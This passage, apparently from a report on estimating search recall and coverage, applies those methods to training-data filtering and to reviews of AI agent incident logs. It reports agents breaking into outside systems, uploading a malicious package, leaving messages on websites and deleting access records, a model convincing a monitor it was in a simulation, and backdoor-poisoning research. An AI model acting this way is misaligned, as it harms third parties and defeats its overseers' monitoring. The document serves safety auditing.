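Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two searches. If search A finds a true instances, search B finds b, and m of these are the same, then

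estimated total = a × b / m

The share of B's instances that A also found, m/b, estimates A's recall. Dividing a by that recall gives an estimate of the total. Suppose a word search finds 600 pages on mending teapots and a classifier finds 500, with 400 in common. The estimated total is 750. Together the searches found 700 different pages, so their combined recall would be about 93%.

This takes far less work than an elusion sample because people need to check only the flagged items. However, it assumes that the searches miss items independently. Suppose there are really 1,500 pages, half in familiar wording and half in slang that neither search detects. If the word search finds 80% of the familiar pages and the classifier independently finds two-thirds of them, the counts are again 600, 500 and 400. The estimate is still 750, but combined recall is 47%.

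No one could tell from the three counts that the other 750 pages exist. Combined recall is therefore probably lower than the formula's estimate when the searches are built from the same labels. But if one search is good at finding quotations and the other at finding paraphrases, they will find few of the same pages, and the formula will overestimate the total.

### Known and planted items

A searcher who already has some instances can check whether the search finds them. If its recall is r and the n known items are a random sample of all instances, it finds every one of them with probability rⁿ. The lowest recall that still gives this result a 5% chance is

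95% lower bound on recall = 0.05^(1/n)

| Known items, all found again | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Anthropic's September search, which found its three original incidents again, would thus have a guaranteed recall of only 37%. Even that figure is too high if the known incidents were easier to find than the others, which is often the case because someone has already found them.

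A searcher can make n as large as they like by planting artificial items, but the bound then applies only to items like the planted ones. Chen and colleagues' synthetic documents turned out to be an unreliable guide to real data. The planted items also need to stay hidden from the people who build the search, who may otherwise tune it to find them.

A random sample of real instances would avoid these problems, but the searcher has to find those instances first. If one document in 10,000 is hazardous, finding 29 by random sampling means labeling about 290,000 documents, almost the same number as in the elusion sample for 90% recall. But the searcher can reuse the 29 documents to test other searches, as long as the developers don't see them.

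### Continuous active learning

Lawyers who must hand over all relevant documents to an opponent often use software that learns from their decisions. Medical researchers often use it too when writing systematic reviews, which aim to gather every study on a question. In continuous active learning, a reviewer labels a few documents, and the program trains a classifier on those labels and ranks the unread documents. The reviewer labels the top batch, the program retrains and ranks again, and the cycle repeats until the reviewer stops.

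Active learning reduces the lawyers' problem of missing documents that used terms they hadn't thought to search for. Once a reviewer marks a document that uses both "trap correction" and "wire warp", the classifier can start to find others that use "wire warp", without anyone having to search for that term. It may still never find a group of documents that shares no words with those already found.

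The Total Recall Track tested such systems in 2015 and 2016 at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) describes the second year. Each system submitted documents one at a time to a server, which immediately revealed whether each was relevant. The main collection had 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida, which systems searched for documents on 34 topics, such as bottled water and the 2000 election recount. Teams also had to declare when they would have stopped searching.

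The organisers supplied a fully automatic active-learning program as a baseline, and no team consistently beat it in either year. Its average recall on the emails was 68% when it had submitted as many documents as there were relevant ones, 86% at twice that number and 93% at four times. The baseline's recall was about 95% at its chosen stopping point, compared with 74% for each of two commercial teams that combined software with manual searching.

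The organisers also had three other assessors judge 50 documents per topic and estimated recall from these by stratified sampling.

| Who decides what is relevant | Baseline | Two manual teams |
|---|---|---|
| Original assessor | 95% | 74% |
| Majority of three other assessors | 88% | 71–74% |
| One other assessor alone | 70–73% | 57–60% |

Grossman and colleagues attribute much of the fall to assessors who wrongly mark documents as relevant, which lowers even a perfect system's measured recall. But the baseline's lead also shrinks, from 21 points to between 10 and 17, so part of it may come from fitting the original assessor's judgements, which the program received after every document. In a later paper, *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, the same researchers investigated how much of the differences might be due to chance and inconsistent adherence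 to the rules. Active learning still did very well, and its recall was slightly higher for the documents the assessors considered important.

### Why stopping when the hits dry up is risky

A reviewer might stop a search after reading 50 irrelevant documents in a row. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) tested this rule in simulations on 21 completed reviews. It saved 41% of the reading on average but fell short of 95% recall in 39% of cases.

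The last 50 documents read are the ones the classifier ranked highest among those left, so they aren't a random sample. A run without hits may mean that few relevant documents remain, or that the classifier can't recognise the rest. A low share of relevant documents among the unread ones doesn't show that recall is high either. If 2% of the unread documents are relevant, recall may be high when few documents are unread and low when many are.

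Random samples can also mislead if the reviewer keeps testing until the result is good enough. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) gives an example in which every document is relevant and the goal is 50% recall. Before the review starts, someone draws a random sample of ten documents. The reviewer stops after coming across five of them, since estimated recall is then 50%. But the fifth of ten random documents comes, on average, 5/11 of the way through the collection, so expected recall is only 45%. Recall falls short because the reviewer stops as soon as the estimate reaches the goal, which tends to happen early when the sample overestimates recall.

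The same bias affects a common legal practice in which reviewers sample the unread documents, stop if none is relevant, and otherwise continue and sample again later. Suppose recall is too low and each sample has a 5% chance of containing no relevant document. If recall hardly improves between samples, reviewers who take up to ten samples have a 40% chance of stopping too early.

Another method estimates the total number of relevant documents from an initial sample and stops the review after finding 95% of that number. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculate that, with a sample of 1,000 from 20,000 documents, of which 500 are relevant, the estimate is too low in 48% of cases and the review stops short of 95% recall. In 29% of cases, the estimate is so high that the reviewer never reaches the target and reads everything.

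### Stopping rules with a guarantee

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen propose that the reviewer switch from ranked to random reading near the end. After each document, the program calculates the smallest number of remaining relevant documents that would put recall below 95%. It then calculates the chance that the reviewer would have found so few relevant documents if that many remained. The review stops when this chance is below 5%.

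One of their test collections had 5,999 papers, 47 of them relevant. After the reviewer had found 45 of these, 5,029 papers remained, and the rule had to exclude the possibility that three or more were relevant. That requires reading about 3,200 papers at random without finding another relevant one. Across all the collections, the rule missed its target in 3.3% of cases and saved only 15% of the reading. A variant that treats recently ranked documents as if they were random did slightly better, missing the target in 1% of cases and saving 17%. This variant relies on the classifier ranking relevant documents no worse than chance. The researchers did not formally correct for repeated testing, although the simulations suggest that this did little harm.

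Lewis and colleagues avoid repeated testing by fixing the stopping point in advance. Someone labels random documents until the sample contains a chosen number of relevant ones, and the review stops when it has found a set number of those same relevant documents. The table gives both numbers for 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%. The last column shows how many random documents someone must label if one in 10,000 is relevant.

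| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find | Random documents to label |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 140,000 |
| 22 | 21 | 220,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 500,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 1.58 million |

Using the smallest sample often makes legal review more expensive overall. If the sample has only 14 relevant documents, the search must find all 14, which may require reading almost to the end of the collection to reach one unusual document. For one topic, the highest cost in 100 simulations was 14 times greater with 14 relevant documents in the sample than with 30. Lewis and colleagues treat recall above the target as waste, since a company that must hand over 80% of its relevant documents doesn't want to hand over 90%. A developer removing hazardous documents would welcome the extra recall, so the case for larger samples is weaker for developers.

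Many reviewers do not report a stopping rule. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 published reviews in which software had excluded studies that nobody read. In 57 of them, the reviewers did not report how they decided when to stop screening, and only seven of the 96 discussed possible bias from the exclusions.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models could make it practical to label large samples. By the estimates in the previous section, a model with 70 billion parameters could label 300,000 documents for about 0.2% of the compute that EleutherAI needed to train one of its models. However, the model may not recognise the instances that the search missed.

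When language models screen papers for literature reviews, recall can depend heavily on the threshold for inclusion. In *SESR-Eval* (2025), models rated papers by title and abstract, and recall fell from 100% to 23% as the researchers raised the rating needed for inclusion. They suggest that a useful model would have a recall above 95% and a precision of about 50%, with a person checking the papers it selects. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) recommends setting a minimum recall before using a model in a review and reporting the share of relevant studies it misses. Setting the minimum in advance prevents a reviewer from choosing one afterwards that the model happens to meet.

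*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) illustrates the problem of shared misses. Four screening procedures together kept 922 of 1,131 records for full reading. No procedure kept the other 209, so nobody retrieved those papers. GPT-5.4 later rescreened the records and kept 13 of the 209. The researchers reread those 13 titles and abstracts and judged 11 clearly irrelevant, but could not rule out the other two without the full papers.

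Two doubtful papers would hardly change the recall estimates. But the GPT-5.4 run was another search, not a random sample, so it gives little information about the remaining 196. A person could have read a random sample of them, or even all 209, in a few days. When hundreds of millions of documents are unflagged, the searcher depends much more on the labeller's recall. If a language model recognises only half of the instances in an elusion sample, true elusion is about twice the measured figure. To measure the model's recall, the searcher needs expert labels for documents that the model labels harmless, which brings back much of the original cost.

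### From legal review to training corpora

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test collections had between 284 and 8,911 documents each, of which roughly 1% to 35% were relevant. The largest collection at TREC in 2016 had 2.1 million emails. Lewis and colleagues describe a prevalence of 1% to 3% as typical or even low for legal work. In the worked example, prevalence is 0.01%.

The difference in prevalence matters more for sampling than the difference in size. When the search flags only a small part of the collection, the number of unflagged items to label, with no instance among them, is approximately

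n = 3 / (prevalence × (1 − target recall))

For 90% recall, this gives 1,000 items to label at a prevalence of 3% and 300,000 at 0.01%, whether the collection has ten million items or ten billion. A law firm can label 1,000 documents in a few days.

For the rarest hazards, sampling stops being useful. Anthropic's September search found only seven runs among 481 million transcripts, so a single miss would bring recall below 90%. The first stage left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. To be 95% confident that none of these was a miss, Anthropic would have to label 95% of them, or about 448 million. Investigators then have to rely on known or planted items and on different searches, all of which depend on assumptions.

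The size of the collection does affect the search itself. Blair and Maron note that two earlier, more favourable studies used fewer than 760 documents. In their larger collection, a single word could return more than 10,000 documents, so the searchers added words to get a manageable number and lost relevant documents each time. A classifier that scores every item doesn't need this narrowing, but relevant items can still be missed if people can read only some of those it flags. Active learning may also work less well in a training corpus than at TREC, because there are far more harmless documents that could be ranked above the hazardous ones.

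### OpenAI's estimates for rare conversations

Rarity also makes prevalence hard to measure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of conversation.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, plans or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
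| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These numbers depend on the unit and the definition. For psychosis and mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages. For suicide, the user figure includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on figures for such rare events. The first section's definitions show why. For a detector with recall r and false positive rate f, they give

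prevalence = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a detector with a recall of 80% flags 0.01% of messages. If it never flags a harmless message, true prevalence is 0.0125%. If it wrongly flags five in every 100,000 harmless messages, true prevalence is about 0.006%, and if it wrongly flags nine, about 0.001%. Raising the false positive rate by less than one in 10,000 therefore reduces the estimate by a factor of ten. These error rates are illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish its detector's recall or false positive rate with the estimates.

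Recall calculated from an estimate of prevalence has the same uncertainty. In the worked example, 38,000 hits amount to 95% recall if one document in 10,000 is hazardous, but 48% if one in 5,000 is. Trends are more reliable than levels when the detector and definitions stay the same, because the errors are then roughly constant. OpenAI expects to keep changing both, and cautions that its future figures may not be directly comparable with these.

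## Coverage: whether the right records were searched

Every estimate in the previous section describes the collection that the searcher chose. A random sample of unflagged items can reveal how many instances the search missed there, but it contains nothing from a server that nobody thought to include. Coverage is the share of the relevant items that were in the searched collection at all. The recall of the whole search is then a product:

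overall recall = coverage × recall within the collection

Suppose a company's agents produced 200 transcripts about mending teapots. The company's main log holds 120 of them, and the other 80 are on a contractor's server. A search of the main log finds 114. Its recall within the log is 95% and its coverage is 60%, so it has found 57% of all the transcripts. A perfect matcher would raise that share only to 60%. Using the existing matcher to search the contractor's server as well would raise it to about 95%, if the matcher works equally well on those files.

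This search would pass all the tests in the previous section. An elusion sample from the main log would contain almost no misses, a second search of the log would find mostly the same items, and the search would find items planted in the log. Only evidence from outside the log can reveal the gap, such as a customer's complaint about a teapot that appears in no transcript.

Training corpora have this problem to a lesser degree because a developer usually has a list of the files the model will train on, but the developer can still overlook part of the corpus. EleutherAI's models trained on about 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens of annealing data. Filtering only the general text would have covered 91% of the tokens and probably a smaller share of the hazardous documents, since the blocklist flagged a larger share of the annealing data. Logs are harder to list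 completely because different teams, contractors and programs write them.

### Anthropic's first scan

Anthropic's two searches in 2026 illustrate a gap in coverage. All the figures are Anthropic's own. The first search, a review of 141,006 test runs, began on 23 July. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, had found three incidents by the next day, and published them on 30 July.

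In each incident, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth. The July scan had relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents decide what to look for, because there were so many transcripts and Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In one, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's machine after accidentally cutting off its own target and failing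 to abort the task.

Anthropic's wording suggests that the missing transcripts were not among the 141,006. If so, the July review found all three of the incidents now known to be in its collection, but the collection contained only three of the four known incidents. Overall recall was therefore at most 75%, and searching the 141,006 transcripts could not have revealed this. The gap also led Anthropic to write incorrectly in July that the earliest incidents dated to April.

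Anthropic reviewed transcripts of the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. But the incidents had happened because Anthropic was wrong about which machines were connected, so a selection based on the same beliefs could easily leave out the runs that matter.

### The second scan

The first stage of the September scan looked for signs of internet access in the transcripts themselves, so the scan did not depend on knowing which environments were connected. It covered 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as the first scan. Anthropic says it included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many evaluations on other subjects, the environments in which models practise tasks during training, and the logs of subagents (helpers that another agent starts). Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts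 and found the four incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

That is fairly good evidence that such incidents were much rarer in the added records. The July review found one incident per 47,000 runs. At the same rate, the larger collection would have held about 10,000 incidents, and even a search with 1% recall would have found about 100. The low rate is plausible because all four incidents came from exercises built by a single partner.

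The scan is much weaker evidence that no fifth incident exists. By the known-item bound from the previous section, finding four out of four is compatible with a recall as low as 47%, even if the four were a random sample of all incidents. They were not, because an earlier search with AI agents had already found three of them. Counting the seven runs involved instead of the four incidents would raise the bound to 65%, but four of those runs repeated the same evaluation and attacked the same company, so they are hardly separate tests.

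A test that Anthropic ran afterwards gives a reason to doubt a model's judgement here. Anthropic applied new offline monitors, which read a model's chain of thought after a run, to the known incidents. The monitors missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model had written so persuasively that it was in a simulation that the monitor judged no real harm was taking place. Anthropic reports that its live blocking monitors do catch such behaviour reliably, and that the classifiers in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

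Reviewers might be harder to mislead if they saw outside systems' responses without the model's commentary. In the same investigation, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each response on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the responses to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised real systems in only 1% of its actions. The September scan found the Mythos 5 incident, so its reviewing stage evidently avoided the monitors' mistake in that case, but the published account does not explain how.

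The second scan's coverage was also incomplete. Anthropic included "many", but not all, evaluations on subjects other than cybersecurity. Its list doesn't mention customers' conversations, although it ends with "and more". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. In the institute's own tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which it had deliberately been given access to. The September assessment leaves this incident for later. A developer's internal search could miss such a case if only the outside tester keeps the transcripts.

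METR may be able to check some of this, because its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to employees and to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents. Access to those transcripts lets it look for omissions, which a reviewer limited to a prepared set of records could not do. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR had apparently not published findings on the incidents by early November, when it released a report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from the incident investigation.

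METR also has logs from the evaluations it runs. After an initial scan of these logs, METR (2026) wrote that it currently had no evidence of agents hacking third parties and promised a fuller account. This wording is suitably cautious, because an initial scan can miss incidents or leave out relevant logs, and METR published neither the scan's recall nor its coverage.

### OpenAI's continuing review

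OpenAI is still reviewing 50 petabytes of logs, and the number of known cases has risen during the review. At first OpenAI named Hugging Face and said that its agent had also compromised four accounts at four other companies. Around the end of July, The Indian Express carried a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that the review had found more escapes. One source said that none of the agents were thought to have left OpenAI's network. Reuters could not establish the number of escapes.

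In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites. OpenAI's chief executive described an "extensive and ongoing review" of agents' internet use during training and evaluation, according to the Associated Press report in SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that by 1 October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and still considered Hugging Face the most serious case.

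The count rose partly because people read more logs, but it also includes warnings about possible weaknesses, so 100 notifications do not mean 100 incidents like the first. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* describes the review as covering activity that nobody explicitly requested and that took place on external systems. By that definition, the review would not count the escapes that reportedly stayed inside OpenAI's network.

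An unfinished review gives a lower limit on the total. Suppose a company has read 10 of its 50 petabytes and found 20 incidents. If the part it has read is typical, the whole log contains about 100. The part OpenAI has read may not be typical, because the company told ITPro that it is prioritising its review by the type and severity of the impact on third parties. If that ordering works, reviewers find the serious incidents first, and extrapolation overestimates their number. It may also underestimate the number of minor ones, because reviewers have left the records where those are most common until later. A small random sample from the unread part would be a better guide, unless the incidents are as rare as Anthropic's.

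### Cases that outsiders found

Outsiders cannot read a company's logs, but they can test the coverage of its search against what its agents left on other people's websites. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* cites a Reuters report, based on work by six independent investigators, that OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another on ten more websites. These included a schoolteacher's chemistry site and the personal pages of Polish technology workers. The agents had not hacked the sites, and their edits resembled spam. OpenAI said it was also examining such lower-severity activity, but a review that starts with the most serious cases will reach it late.

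Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, publishes findings of this kind. Its *Incident Investigations* listed five between 23 September and 14 October 2026. Of the first two, one concerns early agent activity and attempted hacking visible on urlquery.net, a public service that scans websites for malware, and the other concerns aggressive attempts to get public data from American and Canadian government sites. The later three come from Transluce's volunteer blog. One of these describes agents that tried to get round website restrictions while working on public benchmarks, but did not establish that any succeeded. It names models from MiniMax, Zhipu and xAI.

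The company responsible can use each of these cases as a known item, looking up the website and date in its own logs to see whether its search had already flagged the run. If the run is in the collection but wasn't flagged, the matcher missed it, whereas a run missing from the collection indicates a coverage gap. A company that had independently found nine out of ten publicly traced cases would have some evidence of good overall recall, though only for actions that leave a public trace.

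Outsiders often don't know which company to ask. Transluce marks the model and operator as unknown in the other two volunteer reports. One is about searches of historical newspapers, and the other is about agents that analysed a piano recording for an exam question. In one case the agents' code was spread over 42 web addresses, so anyone who found a single address would have seen only a fragment. A developer could compare those addresses with its logs, but if it found no match, it would still need to check whether the logs were complete.

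Outside traces can also confirm what a company has disclosed. Anthropic's July post described the malicious PyPI package without naming it. *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026) recounts how a member of an online group that tracks agents identified the package, apparently about a month before posting about it in early September. This is evidence that the disclosure matched real events, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's search missed anything.

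Victims are a less dependable source. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing. The number of known incidents also depends on how many companies have searched. Meta disclosed a similar break-in by one of its models in August, according to Nairametrics. A developer that has never searched its logs will have no incidents to report, whatever its models have done.

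### Records that are missing, scattered or private

Some records are missing because companies commonly delete logs after a fixed period, to save storage or to keep promises to customers, and some programs never write any. If incidents are spread evenly over a year and a company keeps its logs for three months, coverage is at most 25%. If Anthropic had kept its evaluation transcripts for only six months, those from the January incident would have been gone by the end of July, before Anthropic discovered it. Keeping logs for longer also carries a risk, because old logs full of personal details and passwords are worth stealing.

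Other records are held in several places. An exercise like the ones in Anthropic's incidents may leave a transcript with the model's developer, activity records on the partner's practice machines, and connection records with a cloud provider. If an agent starts a subagent, the main transcript may contain only the subagent's closing summary. Live monitoring can have similar gaps in coverage. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said it had real-time monitoring but had not used it "for this threat surface" because of a misunderstanding with its partner.

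The available records may also fail to show what happened. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that Asymmetric Security, a forensics firm, found that agents working on 55 websites had deleted access records or left them unreadable. The firm could not tell whether the agents had meant to hide anything.

Privacy rules create a different gap, because a company may store conversations that its staff are not free to read. Some business customers also arrange for the provider to store nothing. When conversations are stored, an investigator can partly close the gap by having a program search them and showing people only the flagged ones. But nobody can draw an ordinary elusion sample from these records, since that would mean reading random private conversations.

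### Comparing the collection with an inventory

A searcher can look for gaps by comparing the collection with records kept for another purpose, such as the evaluation program's list of runs, bills for computing time, or the log of outgoing connections that network equipment may record. If 10,000 runs started and the collection has 9,600 transcripts, 400 are missing. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Connection records would be especially useful because they can identify a run that reached the internet even if its transcript is lost.

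In this example 96% of the runs are in the collection, but coverage in the sense used here may be much lower. If 20 of the 10,000 runs contained an incident and eight of those are among the missing 400, coverage is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The missing runs may well be unusual, since a run that crashes or lasts too long is more likely to leave an incomplete record. The incident runs at Anthropic each took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. One ended when the session timed out, and another when the model used up its token allowance.

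Anthropic found a gap in its own coverage by accident when it assembled transcripts for METR. This in effect produced a second list of runs, which included some that were missing from the first. If Anthropic had deliberately compared two such lists in July, it might have found the January incident several weeks earlier.

### Clustering conversations

All the searches so far start from some idea of what to look for. An investigator who has never imagined agents leaving messages on a chemistry teacher's website will not write a query for it. Clustering sorts a whole log into groups of similar transcripts, so people can notice patterns they had not thought to search for. It also makes some private logs accessible, because people can read descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations.

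Anthropic's system Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024, works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation by answering a set question, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out personal details.
2. A second model turns each summary into an embedding, and a program groups the embeddings that lie close together.
3. A language model reads some of the summaries from each group and writes a title and description.
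4. The system discards groups that come from too few people or conversations, checks the rest for private details, and arranges them in a hierarchy for analysts to browse.

In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with about 94% accuracy. The strongest case for clustering comes from real use, where Clio revealed a network of accounts all producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that judged conversations one at a time would have had nothing to flag.

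Clio is a poor tool for finding rare incidents. A random sample of one million of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would have about a 1.5% chance of containing any of the seven incident runs. Even if Clio processed all the transcripts, seven runs would be too few to form a group, and if they did form one, the privacy rule in the fourth step would remove it. Lowering the minimum group size would help with internal evaluation logs, where privacy matters less.

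The question used in the first step strongly affects the groups. If the question is what task the model was doing, the summary of each of the seven runs would be "a capture-the-flag exercise", and the system would group them with thousands of ordinary runs. If the question is which outside systems the model contacted and what it did there, the system might separate the seven from the ordinary runs. An analyst can run the system several times with different questions, but each question is still a guess about what might matter, though a much broader one than a search term.

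Later systems have mostly kept this design. In 2025 researchers at Google proposed Urania, which adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published groups. The limit makes the output almost the same whether or not a particular conversation is in the log, which protects users but also hides any incident that occurs only once.

Clusters can also occasionally reveal a gap in coverage. If a company knows it ran a large set of exercises in January but no cluster resembles them, the transcripts may be missing from the collection, and someone can look for them.

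## What misses and false alarms cost

Even a search that covers all the right records will miss some instances and flag some harmless items. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the best threshold depends on the consequences of each.

### A rule for setting the threshold

Let p be the probability that an item is hazardous, c_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative) and c_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Leaving the item unflagged has an expected cost of p × c_FN, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP. Flagging therefore costs less when

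p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the searcher should flag only items that are more likely hazardous than not. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the searcher should flag any item whose probability of being hazardous is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Only 0.9% of the flagged documents in the first section's worked example were hazardous, but a developer who weighs the errors this way should still remove most of the flagged documents. The exceptions are the lowest-scoring documents, whose own probability may be below 0.1% even though the average is 0.9%.

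The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in 1,000 items given a probability of 0.1% is hazardous. Raw classifier scores are rarely calibrated. Half of the earlier classifier's training examples were hazardous, so in a corpus with one hazardous document in 10,000, a score of about 0.91 corresponds to a true probability of 0.1%. A developer who flagged every score above 0.001 would remove documents with as little as a one in ten million chance of being hazardous, which would make sense only if a miss were ten million times as bad as a false alarm.

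A threshold can also be converted back into the relative costs it implies. EleutherAI's classifier removed documents that scored above 0.0105. A third of its training examples were hazardous, compared with about 11% of the web documents that the blocklist passed to it, according to Llama's labels. If the classifier's scores were calibrated for the training mix, a web document at the threshold would have about a 0.26% chance of being hazardous, which implies that a miss is roughly 380 times as costly as a false alarm. EleutherAI did not derive the threshold from costs, and neural networks are often overconfident, so this figure is only a rough guide to its priorities.

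Checking calibration requires labelling items with scores near the threshold. If each has a 0.1% probability of being hazardous, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten hazardous items, give or take three, so even this much labelling gives only a rough estimate.

The harm an error does depends on what happens to flagged items. Losing one harmless page from a corpus of 400 million does almost no damage, so a developer can set a very low threshold for removing pages. Blocking a harmless reply deprives a user of an answer they may have needed, although they can ask again in other words. A report to the police is much harder to undo, and may bring officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel. The same item can therefore score high enough for one action but not for another. The harm attributed to a miss should also include only what acting on a flag would have prevented.

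### The argument that a few misses do not matter

The rule assumes that each miss does the same harm, however many others there are. In a training corpus this may be wrong. If a model needs 300 documents to learn to mend a teapot, the first 299 misses cost nothing. A developer could use this to argue that a good filter is enough:

1. A model needs many documents to acquire a capability.
2. The filter misses only a few documents, and these are a random mixture, not (for example) everything on one technique.
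3. The model cannot infer the missing knowledge from the rest of its training data, and nobody can supply it later.
4. So a filter with a few misses protects almost as well as a perfect one.

The conclusion is reasonable if the premises are true, but experiments have cast doubt on each of them.

### How many planted documents are enough?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how many documents an attacker would have to plant in a corpus to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. The backdoor they tested was meant to make the model write gibberish, which is harmless. Each planted document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred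 random tokens.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training data. Larger models generally trained on proportionally more ordinary text, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

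The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

This is strong evidence that models can learn some behaviours from few documents, and that the number needn't grow with the corpus. It does not show that 250 papers would teach a model hazardous biology. All 250 planted documents taught the same simple rule, whereas a practical skill such as mending teapots requires knowledge of several things, including lacquers, clamps and drying times. Souly and colleagues note that they tested only a narrow range of backdoors, and did not test whether these would survive the safety training that companies do before release. Another of their backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German,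 slowly weakened when training continued on clean text.

### What models learn from undetected text

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) studied misses for a broader kind of knowledge, the Spanish language. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on simple stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. They had made the Spanish versions by machine translation, so they knew each story's correct label and could let a chosen share of the Spanish through at random.

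With ordinary filtering, the model's grasp of Spanish improved quickly once even a few stories got through. The researchers compared this with their own method, selective gradient masking, which keeps the hazardous text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it:

1. Before training, they reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Here it was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer.
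2. When the model trains on text labelled as Spanish, only the reserved parameters change.
3. When it trains on text confidently labelled as English, the reserved parameters are switched off, so that the model learns to manage without them.
4. Unlabelled text can change any parameter.
5. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

Undetected Spanish changed mainly the reserved parameters, even though nothing forced it to. The researchers let through 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After they zeroed the reserved parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the amount let through. With ordinary filtering, the figure is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

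With 1% of the Spanish undetected, masking left the model's English worse than filtering did, at about the level the filtered model had reached four-fifths of the way through training. The leakage of Spanish fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but these are tiny models, and Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. They measured how well the models predicted text and did not test whether anyone could use them to do something dangerous.

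Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering can work even when the classifier makes mistakes. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and filtered out individual medical tokens, either by hiding them or by preventing the model from learning to predict them. Their best classifier disagreed with their own labels on 11% of test tokens. Even so, an unfiltered model would have needed only 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as their largest model with hidden tokens did. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models.

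An imperfect filter can keep a model from learning most of a large subject, at least for models of this size. But when the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, and further errors had less effect. The flips created both misses and false alarms, so the test does not isolate the effect of misses.

Shilov and colleagues infer from the poisoning results that larger models will need more accurate classifiers, while Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew. Both could be right, since the first claim is about planted documents and the second is about medicine. Rathi and Radford also accept that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

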